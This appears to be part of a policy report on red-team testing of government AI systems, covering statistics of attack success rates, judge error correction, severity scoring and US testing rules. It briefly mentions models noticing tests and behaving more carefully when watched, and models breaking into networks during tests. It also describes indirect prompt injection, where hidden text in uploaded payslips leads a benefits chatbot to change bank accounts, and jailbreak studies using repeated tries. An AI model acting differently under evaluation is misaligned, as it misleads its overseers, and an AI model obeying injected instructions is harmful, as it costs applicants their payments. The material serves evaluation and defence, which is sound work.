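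The same results could produce a different rate. The 12 successes came from six payslips, so 10% of the payslips worked at least once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that researchers use "attack success rate" for both figures, often without explaining how they calculated it. A test report should therefore state what it counts, how many tries each probe received and how it treats errors. If 30 of the 300 attempts had failed because the supplier's server was busy, excluding them would raise the rate from 4% to 4.4%.

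### How precise the rate is

Another 300 attempts would probably not produce exactly 12 successes. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. The Wilson interval works well for low rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96. For 12 successes in 300 attempts, the interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%.

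If none of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, all 300 attempts would fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300). This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a fix worked. Suppose the office changes the system prompt and the next 300 attempts produce six successes. The success rate has halved, but a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 15% of the time even if the change had no effect.

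These calculations assume independent attempts, but five uploads of the same payslip are not independent. A common adjustment divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of attempts per payslip and r is the correlation between attempts on the same payslip. If six payslips work 40% of the time and the other 54 never work, r is 0.375. The 300 attempts then provide only as much information as 120 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 1.7% and 9.2%. Trying 300 different payslips once each would give a more precise overall rate, but the tester would learn less about how reliably any one of them works.

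The office also has to decide whether it wants a rate for these 60 payslips or for the payslips that fraudsters might write. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, describes a similar distinction in NIST's guidance between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across a broader population of similar ones. NIST highlights a class of statistical models that can estimate the uncertainty more precisely if the evaluator specifies them correctly, but no statistical model can correct for test payslips that look nothing like the ones fraudsters upload.

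### What repeated attempts add

A fraudster can try more than once. If each of 25 attempts has an independent 4% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.96^25 ≈ 64%

Using the two ends of the Wilson interval instead of 4% gives 44% and 83%.

This calculation applies to a fraudster who writes a new payslip for every attempt. One who uploads the same payslip 25 times has a much lower chance of success, about 10% in the example, because 90% of payslips never work and the others almost certainly work at least once in 25 tries.

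Attempts may not be independent for other reasons. A fraudster who learns from the chatbot's replies may improve with each attempt. An office that suspends accounts after three suspicious uploads may stop him early. If the office has turned off the randomness in the model's replies, repeating an identical attempt may add little to his chance of success.

Chouldechova's team at Microsoft measured the effect of repeated attempts on Llama 2 models. They sent each of 100 harmful prompts 49 times under each of 49 settings, which included different degrees of randomness. The average success rate per try stayed around 20% except at the highest randomness levels. But the share of prompts that worked at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because prompts that had almost never worked now had a small chance on each try.

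In a separate experiment, the researchers sent each of 160 unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, and 83% of the requests worked at least once. An earlier study reported an 88% success rate for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that repeated tries accounted for much of the jailbreak's apparent strength.

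Some published comparisons give one method far more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study used 392 replies per prompt for its own method but only one for the rival. A method that works on 1% of tries has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. For the same reason, the office shouldn't compare results from an attacker model that gets 100 queries per scenario with results from a fixed probe sent once.

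### When the judge is wrong

A program that checks the payment records will rarely be wrong about whether an account number changed. Other weaknesses, such as an invented rule about rent arrears, require a person or a model to interpret the reply, and either can make mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises. Specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly records as failures. If the tester knows both, the correction is:

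true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 produced the 4% figure. The corrected rate is 0.02 / 0.88, or about 2.3%, which means that about seven of the 300 attacks succeeded. The judge detected six of these and wrongly flagged about six of the 293 failures, so roughly half of its 12 recorded successes are false alarms.

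The correction dates from 1978 and also applies to medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. The office's judge overstates true rates below about 17% and understates higher ones. If half of all attacks worked, it would record 46%. An imperfect judge therefore makes safe and unsafe models look more alike than they are.

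The formula can also give a negative rate. If the judge had recorded five successes in 300, the corrected rate would be about −0.4%. A real rate can't be negative, but the result indicates that false alarms could account for all five successes.

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the office needs people to label a sample of transcripts, known as a calibration set. If they label 100 successful attacks and 100 failed ones, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval from zero to about 6.3% around the corrected rate of 2.3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small calibration sets can make corrected rates and their intervals unstable. When attacks rarely work, most of the uncertainty from calibration comes from the specificity estimate, because a small error in the false-alarm rate affects nearly every attempt. The office should therefore have people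 label more failed attacks than successful ones.

When the judge marks only 12 of 300 transcripts as successful attacks, it may be easier for a person to read all 12. This removes the false alarms, but someone still needs to read a sample of the other 288 to look for attacks the judge missed.

False alarms matter more when an attack tool keeps trying until the judge records a success. Even if the chatbot never fails, a judge with a specificity of 0.98 has about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 25 independent tries. The tool would then report a weakness that doesn't exist. Repeating the same attack on fresh copies of the chatbot helps expose such errors.

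A judge may also make different errors on different targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems have the same true success rate, 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge records a success rate of 60% on one system, where it counts more failed attacks as successes, and 46% on the other, where it misses more successful attacks. An office that compares two vendors therefore needs to check the judge separately on each vendor's model.

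### How model judges compare with people

Model judges agreed closely with people in some recent studies and performed little better than chance in others. The results depend partly on what the judge has to decide and how the researchers chose the sample.

*MobileWorldSafety* (2026) tests agents that operate Android apps. Software first checks the final state of the phone, and a model judge decides only the ambiguous cases. A human expert reviewed 76 of these cases from two agents and agreed with the judge on 70. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had read the injected text. The expert and the judge did not disagree systematically about whether the agent had started a risky action.

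*Chain of Risk* (2026) provides similar evidence for severity scores. Two model judges and three people rated 80 samples from 1 to 5. The models gave the same score as a person on about 87% of final responses, and agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) got mixed results in *INFUSE* when they checked judges on agents that work through a computer's command line. Annotators labelled 219 runs, 100 of which the researchers had chosen because three model judges disagreed about them.

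| Judge | Share of human-labelled successes it found | Share of its recorded successes that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 60% | 71% |
| Majority of three models from different companies | 95% | 93% |

The single judge also disagreed with people on 13 of the 151 runs in which people thought the attack had failed. If those were all false alarms, the same error rate would produce a reported attack success rate of about 9% for an agent that resisted every attack. The judge's uncorrected results would then be useless for measuring a true rate of 4%. But the sample contains unusually many difficult cases, so the judge probably does better on ordinary runs.

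*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) likewise found that an automated grader missed many successful attacks. One person labelled 618 responses, most of them difficult for the grader. The person confirmed 85% of the breaches the grader recorded, but the grader found only 69% of those the person identified, so it understated the attack success rate on these responses. With only one annotator, the study can't show how often another person would have agreed.

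*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to jailbreak attempts. On average, the judges were only slightly better than chance, and they often recorded harmless responses as successful attacks. In one comparison, the highest recorded success rate belonged to Best-of-N, an attack that generates many responses and keeps the one most likely to count as harmful. After the researchers corrected for false alarms, Best-of-N had the lowest rate.

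These results probably understate how well the judges would do in a full test run, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. This left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge. The four judges are also older models. Still, errors on the flagged responses matter because those responses determine the success rate.

The two studies that tried panels reached different results on whether they help. In INFUSE, a majority vote was much closer to human opinion than a single judge was. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong. The difference may come from the judges or from the task, since following an agent's actions differs from deciding whether distorted text is harmful. A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes, so the office would still have to check the panel's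 verdicts against human judgments.

A model judge's accuracy also depends on the subject. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), model judges are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. Advice about housing and food assistance is probably also hard to judge, because an answer can be polite and fluent but wrong about the law.

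Even a perfect judge needs a clear definition of success. Nguyen and colleagues scored each run with both a model judge and a program that looked for concrete evidence, such as an altered file. The two disagreed on about 11% of runs. In about three-quarters of those cases, the model recorded a success but the program found no evidence. A manual check of 50 disagreements suggested that the agent had usually begun to follow the injected instruction without finishing it. The benefits office would have to decide whether to count an attack as a success if its chatbot tried to change an account number but the payment system rejected the request. It could sensibly report attempted and completed changes separately.

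### From a rate to a severity rating

A rare attack can be more serious than a common one. Here are four invented findings from the benefits office:

| Finding | How often it happens | Harm | Exposure | Chatbot's permissions | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text changes a bank account | 4% of attempts | An applicant loses her rent money | Anyone who can upload a document | It can change accounts without approval | Critical |
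| Hidden text makes the chatbot request a change of account | 4% of attempts | The same, if a caseworker approves the request by mistake | Anyone who can upload a document | A caseworker must approve each change | Medium |
| The chatbot invents an eligibility rule | 10% of unusual questions | An applicant misses a deadline | Every applicant, with no attacker involved | It can only give advice | High |
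| A user gets the chatbot to write an insulting poem | 40% of attempts | Mild embarrassment for the office | Anyone, but only the user sees the poem | It can only write text | Low |

The two account findings involve the same weakness in the model at the same rate, but their severity differs because a caseworker now has to approve the change. Exposure also affects the rating. If only ten trained employees could upload documents, the office might reasonably rate the first finding lower, unless those documents came from strangers.

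The office can estimate its expected loss by multiplying the number of attacks by the success rate and the loss from each success. If it receives 500 hostile uploads a month, 4% succeed and each success leads to an $800 payment, the expected loss is about $16,000 a month. Testing can measure the success rate, but the office has to guess the number of attacks or estimate it from past fraud. Expected loss is also a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster, such as the disclosure of every case file at once.

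When testing whether a model could help someone attack a third party, the tester must also consider what that person could do without it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggests identifying the harmful outcome, the attacker's existing abilities and the obstacle that the model removes. The tester then assesses how much the model changes the attack's speed, scale or reliability, the expertise it requires, or the attacker's ability to conceal it. A model that repeats instructions from a public manual adds less risk than one that corrects a beginner's mistakes.

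Security teams usually rate ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives scores from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access it needs, and how it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVSS works well for a flaw such as the office's look-up tool returning any case file without checking who is asking.

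The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is hard to apply to a model that follows a hidden instruction 4% of the time, because it has broad categories for an attack's difficulty but no place for a measured success rate. Its base score is also the same for every customer, while the severity of a prompt injection depends mostly on what each customer has connected to the model. Organisations can adjust the score for their own circumstances, but for a language model that adjustment would account for most of the result. Harms such as discriminatory advice don't fit neatly into the categories CVSS uses for impact, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. An office could use CVSS for flaws in the software around the model and a separate scale for the model's behaviour, as long as both lead to the same few levels of urgency.

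### Scoring the request and the response separately

Scale AI, which sells red teaming to AI developers, businesses and public-sector clients, published its own method for scoring severity in November 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how it works for requests about hacking.

A grader first scores the user's request without seeing the model's response, because a dangerous response can make an ordinary request look malicious, and a harmless response can make a malicious request look innocent. The grader then scores how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. For example, a user who receives a general explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while a user who receives working code only has to find a target.

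The two scores together place the finding at P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). When a model writes a working scanner, the finding is medium if the user wants to check his own code and critical if he has named a victim. Graders score the whole conversation, so an attacker can't avoid a high rating by asking for the scanner in harmless-looking pieces. They also disregard cover stories, such as a claim to be a penetration tester, and score the actual request.

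Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Most people who ask for security help are developers, students or defenders, and refusing to explain a port scanner to them protects nobody. To test for this, Scale writes four requests on the same topic and checks whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 prompts against six models and used a model to judge the responses. An open model did worst, giving harmful responses to 44% of the prompts. All the closed models stayed below 16%, and the two best were below 1%. The judge can't have wrongly flagged many responses from those two, but it may have missed some harmful ones. Scale has a commercial interest in showing that its tests find problems, so a government should ask for the judge's error rates before relying on the ranking.

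The method suits misuse, where a user asks for something harmful and the model provides it, but it would need changes for indirect prompt injection. An applicant who uploads a tampered payslip may ask only whether she qualifies for help, so her request would look harmless even if the chatbot redirected her payment. A grader would have to score the instruction hidden in the payslip as a separate request, and score the chatbot's actions as well as its text.

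Models may also be unreliable at rating severity in specialist fields, so the close agreement in *Chain of Risk* may not hold there. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale developed with CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale tested about 30 models and found that their danger ratings differed significantly from experts'. The models also answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous.

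### What a score supports

The 4% rate means only that these 60 payslips changed the account in 4% of attempts on one version of the chatbot with particular settings. Showing that the chatbot is safe enough for the public requires more evidence. In draft guidance, NIST asks evaluators to document what they are trying to measure and how they will use the results. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that, according to the draft, automated benchmarks work best on structured tasks that are easy to verify and stable over time. Attacks often have none of these qualities, because attackers change their methods.

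The test items may not measure what their label suggests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of "harmful" prompts that included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, they thought only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answered the two acceptable prompts would have behaved properly, but the test would record two successful attacks.

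The choice of test cases can also greatly change the attack success rate. In INFUSE, the average rate without defences was 19.6% across the benchmark. In a test of defences on cases where attacks often worked, the rate started at 58.2% and fell to 14.3% when extra instructions were added to the prompt. An official who compared the 14.3% with the 19.6% average might wrongly conclude that the instructions had made little difference.

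Scores become less reliable when the test leaks into a model's training data, as published probes easily can. Leakage raises the number of correct answers on a benchmark and lowers the success rate in an attack test. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Private probes can leak too, because sending them to a supplier's server gives the supplier a copy. The contract can forbid training on the probes, and the office can keep some in reserve. If attacks succeed 1% of the time with the old probes and 6% with new ones of similar difficulty, the old set is probably no longer useful.

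NIST opened a benchmarking programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. It withholds the test data from developers to guard against leakage. One group of volunteers supplies datasets and another supplies models (NIST, 2026), and those who supply data learn how leading models perform on their task. NIST plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

The programme is still small. It started with three tests and results from a single model. NIST will expand it in four phases, with no fixed dates, towards hundreds of tasks and full automation. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

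AITE doesn't test resistance to attack. An arrangement like AITE's could work for attack probes, but keeping the probes secret wouldn't be enough. A developer who can submit 50 versions of a model and see each score can keep the version that does best. That version may suit the hidden test unusually well even though the developer has never seen the probes. Limiting submissions or running a final test on unused probes would reduce this problem.

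A model might also recognise that it is being tested. Some developers have reported that their models remark on this in their written reasoning. If the model is more careful when it notices signs of a test, such as obviously fictional records, the measured rate will be too low. The tester can check whether more realistic records change the rate, or search the transcripts for remarks about testing. Neither check is conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

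Gray Swan's competition showed that defences can pass fixed tests and still fail against attackers who adapt. The office should therefore report results from fixed tests separately from results of adaptive attacks.

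## Which rules require testing, and who can waive them

A bad test result keeps an AI system out of use only if someone has the authority to reject the system. In the US government, civilian agencies follow a White House memorandum, while the Pentagon follows mainly the annual defence law and its own policies. Both sets of rules call for testing, but neither sets a maximum attack success rate for models, and officials can waive parts of both.

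### Civilian agencies

The main civilian rule is the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued it on 3 April 2025 to replace a Biden administration memorandum. Its strictest requirements apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must presume that some uses are high-impact, including deciding claims for critical federal benefits and checking them for fraud.

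The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so it would not apply to the state benefits office in the earlier examples. If a federal agency ran the same system, the document classifier would presumably count as high-impact when caseworkers relied mainly on its labels. So would a chatbot that decided who qualified for help, though one that only quoted the rule book might not. A system can still count as high-impact even if a caseworker approves each decision. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

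For high-impact AI, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world, and plan how to reduce the risks
- write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by an employee who didn't help to develop the system
- get a signature from the official who accepts the remaining risk
- keep testing the system in use, where feasible, to find problems with its performance or security

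Other requirements cover staff training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback.

An agency without access to a model's code or data can either query the model and observe the outputs (black-box testing) or send evaluation data to the vendor and receive the results. In the second case, the vendor tests its own product and gets a copy of the evaluation data.

None of these requirements mentions attacks, though OMB lists "adversarial evasion or manipulation" among the causes of AI risk. An agency could arguably meet the testing requirement by asking its chatbot 500 ordinary questions about eligibility, without testing how it handles an uploaded payslip that contains a hidden instruction.

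If a high-impact system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it. The employee who reviews the impact assessment can't block a launch, but the official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments. Only the chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary where law and policy allow.

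An agency doesn't need a waiver for a pilot if its chief AI officer certifies that the pilot is limited in scale and duration. The agency then has to apply the minimum practices only where practicable. OMB doesn't cap the number of users or months, so a pilot could expose many applicants to an untested chatbot.

Chief AI officers are also responsible for promoting AI in their agencies, so the officer who decides whether to waive a chatbot's test may want it deployed quickly. OMB and the public can object, but they may learn of a waiver only after the officer has granted it.

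Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had put these practices in place. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, still listed the memorandum as enacted that month. OMB can replace it without asking Congress, as it did with the previous one. The memorandum doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact requirements. Much of the Pentagon's AI therefore comes under other rules.

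### What the 2026 defence act requires

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year to set defence policy. Three sections of the fiscal 2026 act, which became law on 18 December 2025, directly address testing.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress gave the defence secretary 180 days to put a department-wide AI security policy into effect. The policy must address threats including prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction and serialization attacks (typically malicious code hidden in a saved model file). It must also contain standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Congress let the department decide how often to test, and didn't forbid it to use an untested model. The secretary also had to review existing security practices and report any gaps to Congress.

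*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The secretary must write a security framework that covers risks such as poisoned training data, tampering and theft, then change the procurement rules to make contractors follow it. The law also covers software used to evaluate whether an AI system is trustworthy, so a contractor's testing platform would need protection too. The secretary must weigh the security benefits against slower AI development and deployment when drafting the requirements.

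The broadest testing requirement is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). A team led by the head of the CDAO must write a standard assessment framework for the whole department, including performance standards and test procedures. The framework must allow the Pentagon to use assessments by other executive agencies, so a test by CAISI could presumably count. The department must then assess every "major" AI system under the framework. A system is major if it meets three conditions:

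- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It is part of, or materially affects, an information system whose compromise would cause serious harm.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's other functions.

Congress excluded systems used only for research, development or testing. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. An AI tool that helped 40 officers choose targets would not be a major system, while an office assistant with 10,000 users might be. They also note that Congress set no performance thresholds, which they find understandable because a threshold written into law could quickly go out of date. The section also does not require the department to withdraw a system that performs badly.

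| Section of the 2026 act | What is due | Deadline | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Assessment team in place | 1 June 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| 1512 | Department-wide security policy | 16 June 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| 1513 | Update to Congress on the contractor framework | 16 June 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| 1512 | Report on existing security practices | 31 August 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| 1533 | Organisations chosen to lead on AI in each specialised area | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
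| 1533 | Assessment framework finished | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| 1533 | All major systems assessed | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |

The contractor framework itself has no deadline. Basumallik and colleagues wrote in July, after the first three of the four 2026 deadlines had passed, but they don't report whether the Pentagon met them. The department could have met all four without leaving much public evidence, because the updates and briefings go to congressional committees.

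The timetable is slow compared with how often companies release models. If the department adopted a model in January 2026, it might not assess that model under the new framework for almost two years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then.

### Thirty days to deploy

In January 2026, a few weeks after the act became law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a much faster timetable. The CDAO must arrange with vendors for the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. The ability to deploy models this quickly becomes a primary criterion in future purchases.

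The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in statute. The strategy lists test and evaluation as a possible "blocker", along with data sharing, contracting and hiring.

The board can't waive the 2026 act, but it may be able to waive much of what the department does to comply with it. Suppose the security policy under section 1512 requires 1,000 prompt injection attempts before a language model goes live. Because Congress required the policy but left the number of attempts to the department, the board could arguably drop that test for one model without breaking the law. If the department published a summary of each waiver, as civilian agencies generally must, outsiders could at least see how often the board did this.

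Hegseth justifies speed by pointing to competition. The strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) quotes the strategy's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

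This argument has some force even for someone who cares mainly about security, because staff keep using the old model while the new one is tested. If the new model is better at resisting hidden instructions, six months of testing means six more months with the weaker model. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) criticizes the strategy but agrees that the Pentagon needed to clear away many of its old barriers.

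They object that the department has not built up its ability to test. They write that when it opened its most highly classified networks to more AI vendors in May 2026, it did not expand its evaluation infrastructure, workforce or legal capacity to match. They also think hurried testing may slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and then stop using it. The department planned to demonstrate its priority AI projects by July but missed that date, so removing barriers was apparently not enough to keep it on schedule.

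In 2025, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the Pentagon had recently halved its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic tests of weapons and other major systems. She also argued that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the department had allowed when it hired four AI companies that year.

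Halving the office is a serious loss of expertise, but we can't infer from it how many AI tests the department has dropped, because the CDAO and other teams also test AI. Congress has limited some further cuts. Under section 1507 of the 2026 act, the secretary must give Congress a certification before eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

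A 30-day target seems reasonable for an update to a chatbot that testers already know well, but much less so for a new kind of agent. A department with a working harness could probably run a library of 2,400 probes in a few days and still have time for adaptive attacks. It would take longer to invent attacks for an agent with new tools, check the judge against human labels, bring in clinicians, or repair a weakness and test again. Vendors could give the department more time to test, without delaying deployment, by granting testers access before public release, as Anthropic did with CAISI.

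In June 2026, President Trump ordered faster deployment of AI and more consistent testing in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the Pentagon, the director of the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to develop standard testing methods. It is unclear whether they met the resulting deadline of 3 October. Kane and Chaudhry object that the president neither named an office to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable nor directed funding for the work. The Pentagon will have to reconcile the testing methods with the section 1533 framework, which is due eight months after the October deadline.

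### The fiscal 2027 bill

The House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 reuses the section numbers of the 2026 act for different subjects. In the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, section 1512 would create an Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework, and section 1513 deals with autonomous weapons and AI that influences the use of force.

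The framework would aim to deploy AI systems within 30 days of their becoming publicly available. It would apply only to central platforms that serve several parts of the department. The CDAO would have to set up security testing for these platforms, including adversarial testing, and keep a registry of each system's versions, performance and security status. The framework would also have to comply with all applicable testing requirements in law, policy and guidance.

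This would make the 30-day goal part of the law, but as an objective that the department could miss. It would also make adversarial testing a statutory duty, so the Barrier Removal Board couldn't abolish it. The department would still decide how thorough the tests should be, and the board could presumably waive the details. The CDAO would have to report to Congress every year on progress towards the 30-day objective, but this section doesn't require a report on what the tests found. A separate section would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

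These details come from a subcommittee text of May 2026, and later versions may differ. The bill that the full committee approved on 4 June included a rapid deployment framework, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The House passed its bill on 22 July. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* gives the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives 219 to 206.

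The Senate was slower. Its armed services committee approved a version on 12 June that would establish a department-wide "ecosystem" for using AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. On 14 July, a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784, which suggests it had not yet become law. Both chambers must agree on a final text, so the rapid deployment provision could still be changed or removed.

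### Who does the testing

An agency can run its own attacks, ask a national laboratory or pay a contractor. An in-house team knows the work and can test the whole application with its real permissions, but its members may report to the person who wants to launch the system. M-25-21 offers limited protection against this because its independent reviewer must not have helped develop the system but can still report to the same person.

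The head of the CDAO has a similar conflict. This official leads the assessment team under section 1533, while the January strategy makes the CDAO responsible for measuring how quickly the department deploys its priority projects and reporting the results monthly. This is a good reason to have someone else check a sample of the CDAO's tests, though it doesn't mean the tests will be lenient.

National laboratories face less of this pressure because they usually have no stake in another department's launch date. They also have equipment few agencies could afford, such as the Frontier supercomputer, on which Oak Ridge runs Photon. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the June memorandum directs the energy secretary, along with defence and intelligence officials, to formalise partnerships for work that includes joint red teaming. The partners are presumably companies, since Crowell & Moring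 describes the effort as voluntary and intended to support research that the private sector can't undertake alone. The Energy Department's laboratories could do some of this testing, but their scientists would need help from the agency that uses the model. Scientists who may know how to hide an instruction in a payslip probably don't know which benefit rules a chatbot is most likely to get wrong.

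Contractors can supply specialists whom the government would struggle to hire. DefenseScoop's *Army moves to assess AI’s ‘unpredictable behaviors’ and safeguard autonomous systems* describes a contract that the Army awarded in January 2026 for a project called Generative Unwanted Activity Recognition and Defense (GUARD). The contract is worth about $6.3 million if the Army uses every milestone. Advanced Technology International manages it for Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation. Battelle also helps to run Oak Ridge, so laboratories and contractors are not always separate.

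GUARD's software is supposed to produce risk profiles of AI systems. It would represent policies and behaviour as a network of inputs, actions and events, which analysts could study before, during and after field tests. Suppose a drone must never leave its assigned area. The network might show that losing the satellite signal leads the drone to fly towards its last known position, and that this takes it across the boundary. An analyst could find this sequence before it happened in flight.

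The award pays for a prototype, so it isn't evidence that GUARD can find such problems. The notice also mentions launchers and warheads, which makes it hard to tell how much of the money is for the risk software. If the prototype succeeds, the Army expects to award further contracts without competition. That would save time, but the contractor would depend on continued approval from a customer that may want to field the systems being assessed. The Army could reduce this problem by having another team attack some of the systems GUARD rates as low risk.

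The sharpest dispute is over AI companies helping to assess their own products. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes documents from the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts, each worth up to $200 million, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to help the Pentagon anticipate dangers from their upcoming models. The reason given in the contracts is the companies' expertise and their knowledge of what they will build next.

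Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that letting AI companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She wants independent assessments instead. She said the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and tend to emphasise risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. She also questioned whether the companies are fit to help design safeguards, given that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' networks during tests.

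Her objection is strongest where a company's opinion decides whether the government uses its model. Forecasting risks doesn't by itself give a company that power. However, many of the documents are heavily redacted, so the companies' full role is unclear. It would be wasteful to ignore what they know, such as the vulnerabilities that Anthropic documented for CAISI's testers. But a company can supply this information without choosing the attacks or scoring the results.

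Civilian agencies face the same conflict when they send test data to a vendor under M-25-21 and accept the vendor's results. An agency that does this should choose the probes itself, ask for every transcript and repeat some of the tests through its own account.

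## Testing before release and during use

Singapore and the United States have each built a central service so that agencies don't each need their own testing platform. Singapore's Litmus tests finished applications, such as the benefits office's chatbot, including its system prompt and documents. In the United States, GSA tests commercial models before adding them to USAi and leaves agencies to test what they build with those models.

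### Litmus and Sentinel

Litmus takes a development team through five steps. For the benefits office, they would go roughly like this:

1. The office signs up and registers its chatbot.
2. It gives Litmus the chatbot's endpoint, the web address where the chatbot accepts messages from other software, and a key, a secret code that proves Litmus has permission to use it.
3. It chooses tests that suit the chatbot's work.
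4. It runs the tests, either by hand from a web page or automatically as part of its software release process.
5. It receives a report with the results and advice on reducing the risks.

Many software teams use a pipeline that builds and tests every change to their code before releasing it. An agency that puts Litmus in its pipeline can use the tests as a release gate, which blocks a system's release until it passes stated tests or an official waives them. GovTech Singapore says Litmus's results help "inform decisions", so each agency presumably decides for itself whether a bad result stops a release.

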